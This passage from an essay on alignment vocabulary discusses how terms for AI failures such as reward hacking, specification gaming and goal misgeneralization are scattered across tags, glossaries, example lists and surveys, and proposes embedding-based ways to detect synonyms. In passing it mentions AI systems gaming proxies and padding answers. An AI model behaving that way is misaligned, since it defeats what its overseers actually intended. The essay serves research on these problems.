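Readers correct these pages. On the LessWrong discussion page, a user objected that the description asked whether a model is "trying to do what humans want", since a model can share its training objective perfectly and still do something nobody wants if the objective was wrong. The user removed that sentence. In another comment, a user asks how the tag differs from the one on mesa-optimizers and guesses that one may be a subcategory of the other. If users can't tell two tags apart, they will probably file similar posts under either one, and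 a reader who browses only one tag will miss part of the discussion.

### Official glossaries

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a much larger glossary, on trustworthy AI. Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) began work on it in early 2022, as they explain in *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, and it had about 150 terms by May and roughly 500 by the autumn. The version they describe has 511 terms and 379 citations. Each term has space for up to five definitions, plus columns for legal definitions, synonymous terms, related terms and notes.

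The glossary has a place for aliases, but it focuses mainly on words with several meanings. NIST states that it does not want to fix one meaning for each term, and 218 of the 511 terms (43 per cent) have two or more definitions. Listing these definitions helps a reader who has confused two meanings of "alignment" or "robustness", but is less useful to a reader who doesn't know that a second word for the same thing exists.

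When the team found no written definition of a term, it sometimes used the definition of a similar term. If the two terms differ and the notes don't mention the substitution, the glossary wrongly merges them. The citations also give the source of a definition, which may be a standard, a textbook or a dictionary, and aren't meant to guide readers to research on the phenomenon.

NIST maintains the glossary and accepts suggestions by email. It announced the glossary as a beta version, with a final one to follow, and in July 2026 NIST's *Glossary* page still described it that way. Others have copied from it, including the North Carolina Department of Information Technology, whose *AI Glossary* takes its definitions from the March 2023 document unless it notes otherwise. Any mistake or outdated usage in that document therefore reaches people who may never see the original.

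The lexicon published by the CDAO, the American defence department's AI office, defines "agent" separately for AI in general, reinforcement learning and language models, with source documents. The same layout would suit "reward hacking", with one definition for behaviour during training and another for the broad sense.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026), published in February 2026, brings together more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel whose members come from more than 30 countries and international organisations. A glossary tied to dated editions is easy to cite because readers can check which text an author relied on, but a term coined after one edition has to wait for the next.

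Glossaries for the general public leave most of this vocabulary out. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, from autumn 2026, has entries for "alignment", "jailbreak" and "sandbox" but none for goal misgeneralization or reward hacking. Its "AI agent" entry describes agents that pursue a goal and "behave in unexpected ways in order to achieve it", but gives readers no term they could use to look up that behaviour.

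### Lists of examples

A list of examples can connect literatures without settling their vocabulary, because readers can recognize a behaviour whatever its name. DeepMind (2020) reported that its researchers had collected around 60 cases under the name "specification gaming". A researcher who says "reward hacking" can still see that the cases belong to her subject, but she has to find the list first, and its title contains only "specification gaming".

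Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, also published the list on LessWrong as *Specification gaming examples in AI*. That page shows which later posts link to it, including one from February 2026, so it works like a small citation index for the forum that doesn't depend on vocabulary. A title search for "specification gaming" would miss some of these posts, such as one on whether AI should learn human values or human norms and two on morality as cooperation. The links are evidence that people still use the list, but not that anyone still adds to it.

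Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, took more care over sources but covered fewer cases. Of their 26 stories, 16 are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from interviews and publications. An appendix lists the source of each story. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will misbehave. Readers can submit new stories to the project's repository.

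### Detecting synonymous labels automatically

Compiling aliases by hand is slow, and the compilers can only compare names they know. Psychologists have the same trouble with personality traits, and in 2025 Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata showed how software can help. They turned the questions in psychological questionnaires, the questionnaires' scales and the names of the traits into embeddings. Closeness between embeddings helped to predict how strongly two scales correlate when people fill them in. It also revealed suspicious combinations of name and content:

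| | Similar questions | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | No problem | Possible jingle fallacy |
| Different names | Possible jangle fallacy | No problem |

Alignment researchers could adapt the method to compare definitions and descriptions of experiments, since names for AI failures have no questionnaires. Twenty names form 190 pairs. Software could collect ten passages on each name, replace the names with a placeholder, and compare the passages. A person would then check whether the names in each of the 20 most similar pairs share a cause, signature and remedy.

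The method would be less reliable in alignment than in psychology. Descriptions of the two mice that run to the corner of a maze share nearly every word, so the software would probably rate them as almost identical, although only one is a case of goal misgeneralization. It could also miss true matches. A boat that circles for points and a chatbot that pads its answers both exploit a proxy, but their descriptions have little in common. Psychologists can check a suggested match against the answers of thousands of people, but no comparable data exist for most alignment terms.

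Two pairs of terms whose relationship is already known would provide a quick check of the software. "Objective robustness" and "goal misgeneralization" should score as near-synonyms, because the same group used both for the same experiments. "Goal misgeneralization" and "reward hacking" should score lower. If the software ranks the pairs in the wrong order, its other suggestions deserve little trust.

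A language model could instead read the definitions and judge whether they match. It can reason about whether the reward was correct, which a comparison of embeddings can't. But its training text probably includes papers that wrongly treat two phenomena as one, so it may confidently repeat the mistake. Its answers would be easier to check if it quoted the sentence in each source that states the training reward.

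### Testing whether reconnection worked

A survey succeeds if later authors find and use work they would otherwise have missed. One test is to compare the separation ratio between two groups of papers before and after the survey. Suppose the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Some of that increase may have happened without the survey, because names often become better known with time. A comparison family with parallel names but no survey would show how much change to expect anyway. If its ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.42 over the same years, then 0.12 of the 0.20 increase would probably have happened without the survey, leaving about 0.08 that may be due to it.

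The count of links between the two groups has to exclude the survey's own references, because a survey that cites 100 works from each group raises the count even if nobody reads it. Later authors may also cite the survey instead of the original papers. The ratio would then barely change, although a reader could now get from one group to the other in two steps, through the survey. Counting these two-step routes separately would show whether the survey connects the groups.

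It is too early to run this test on the Fudan survey because most papers that appeared within a few months of April 2026 were under way before anyone could read it. A glossary or tag page is harder to assess because authors rarely cite one. Its maintainers could track visitor behavior, such as how many people arrive through an alias and then open a paper that uses another name.
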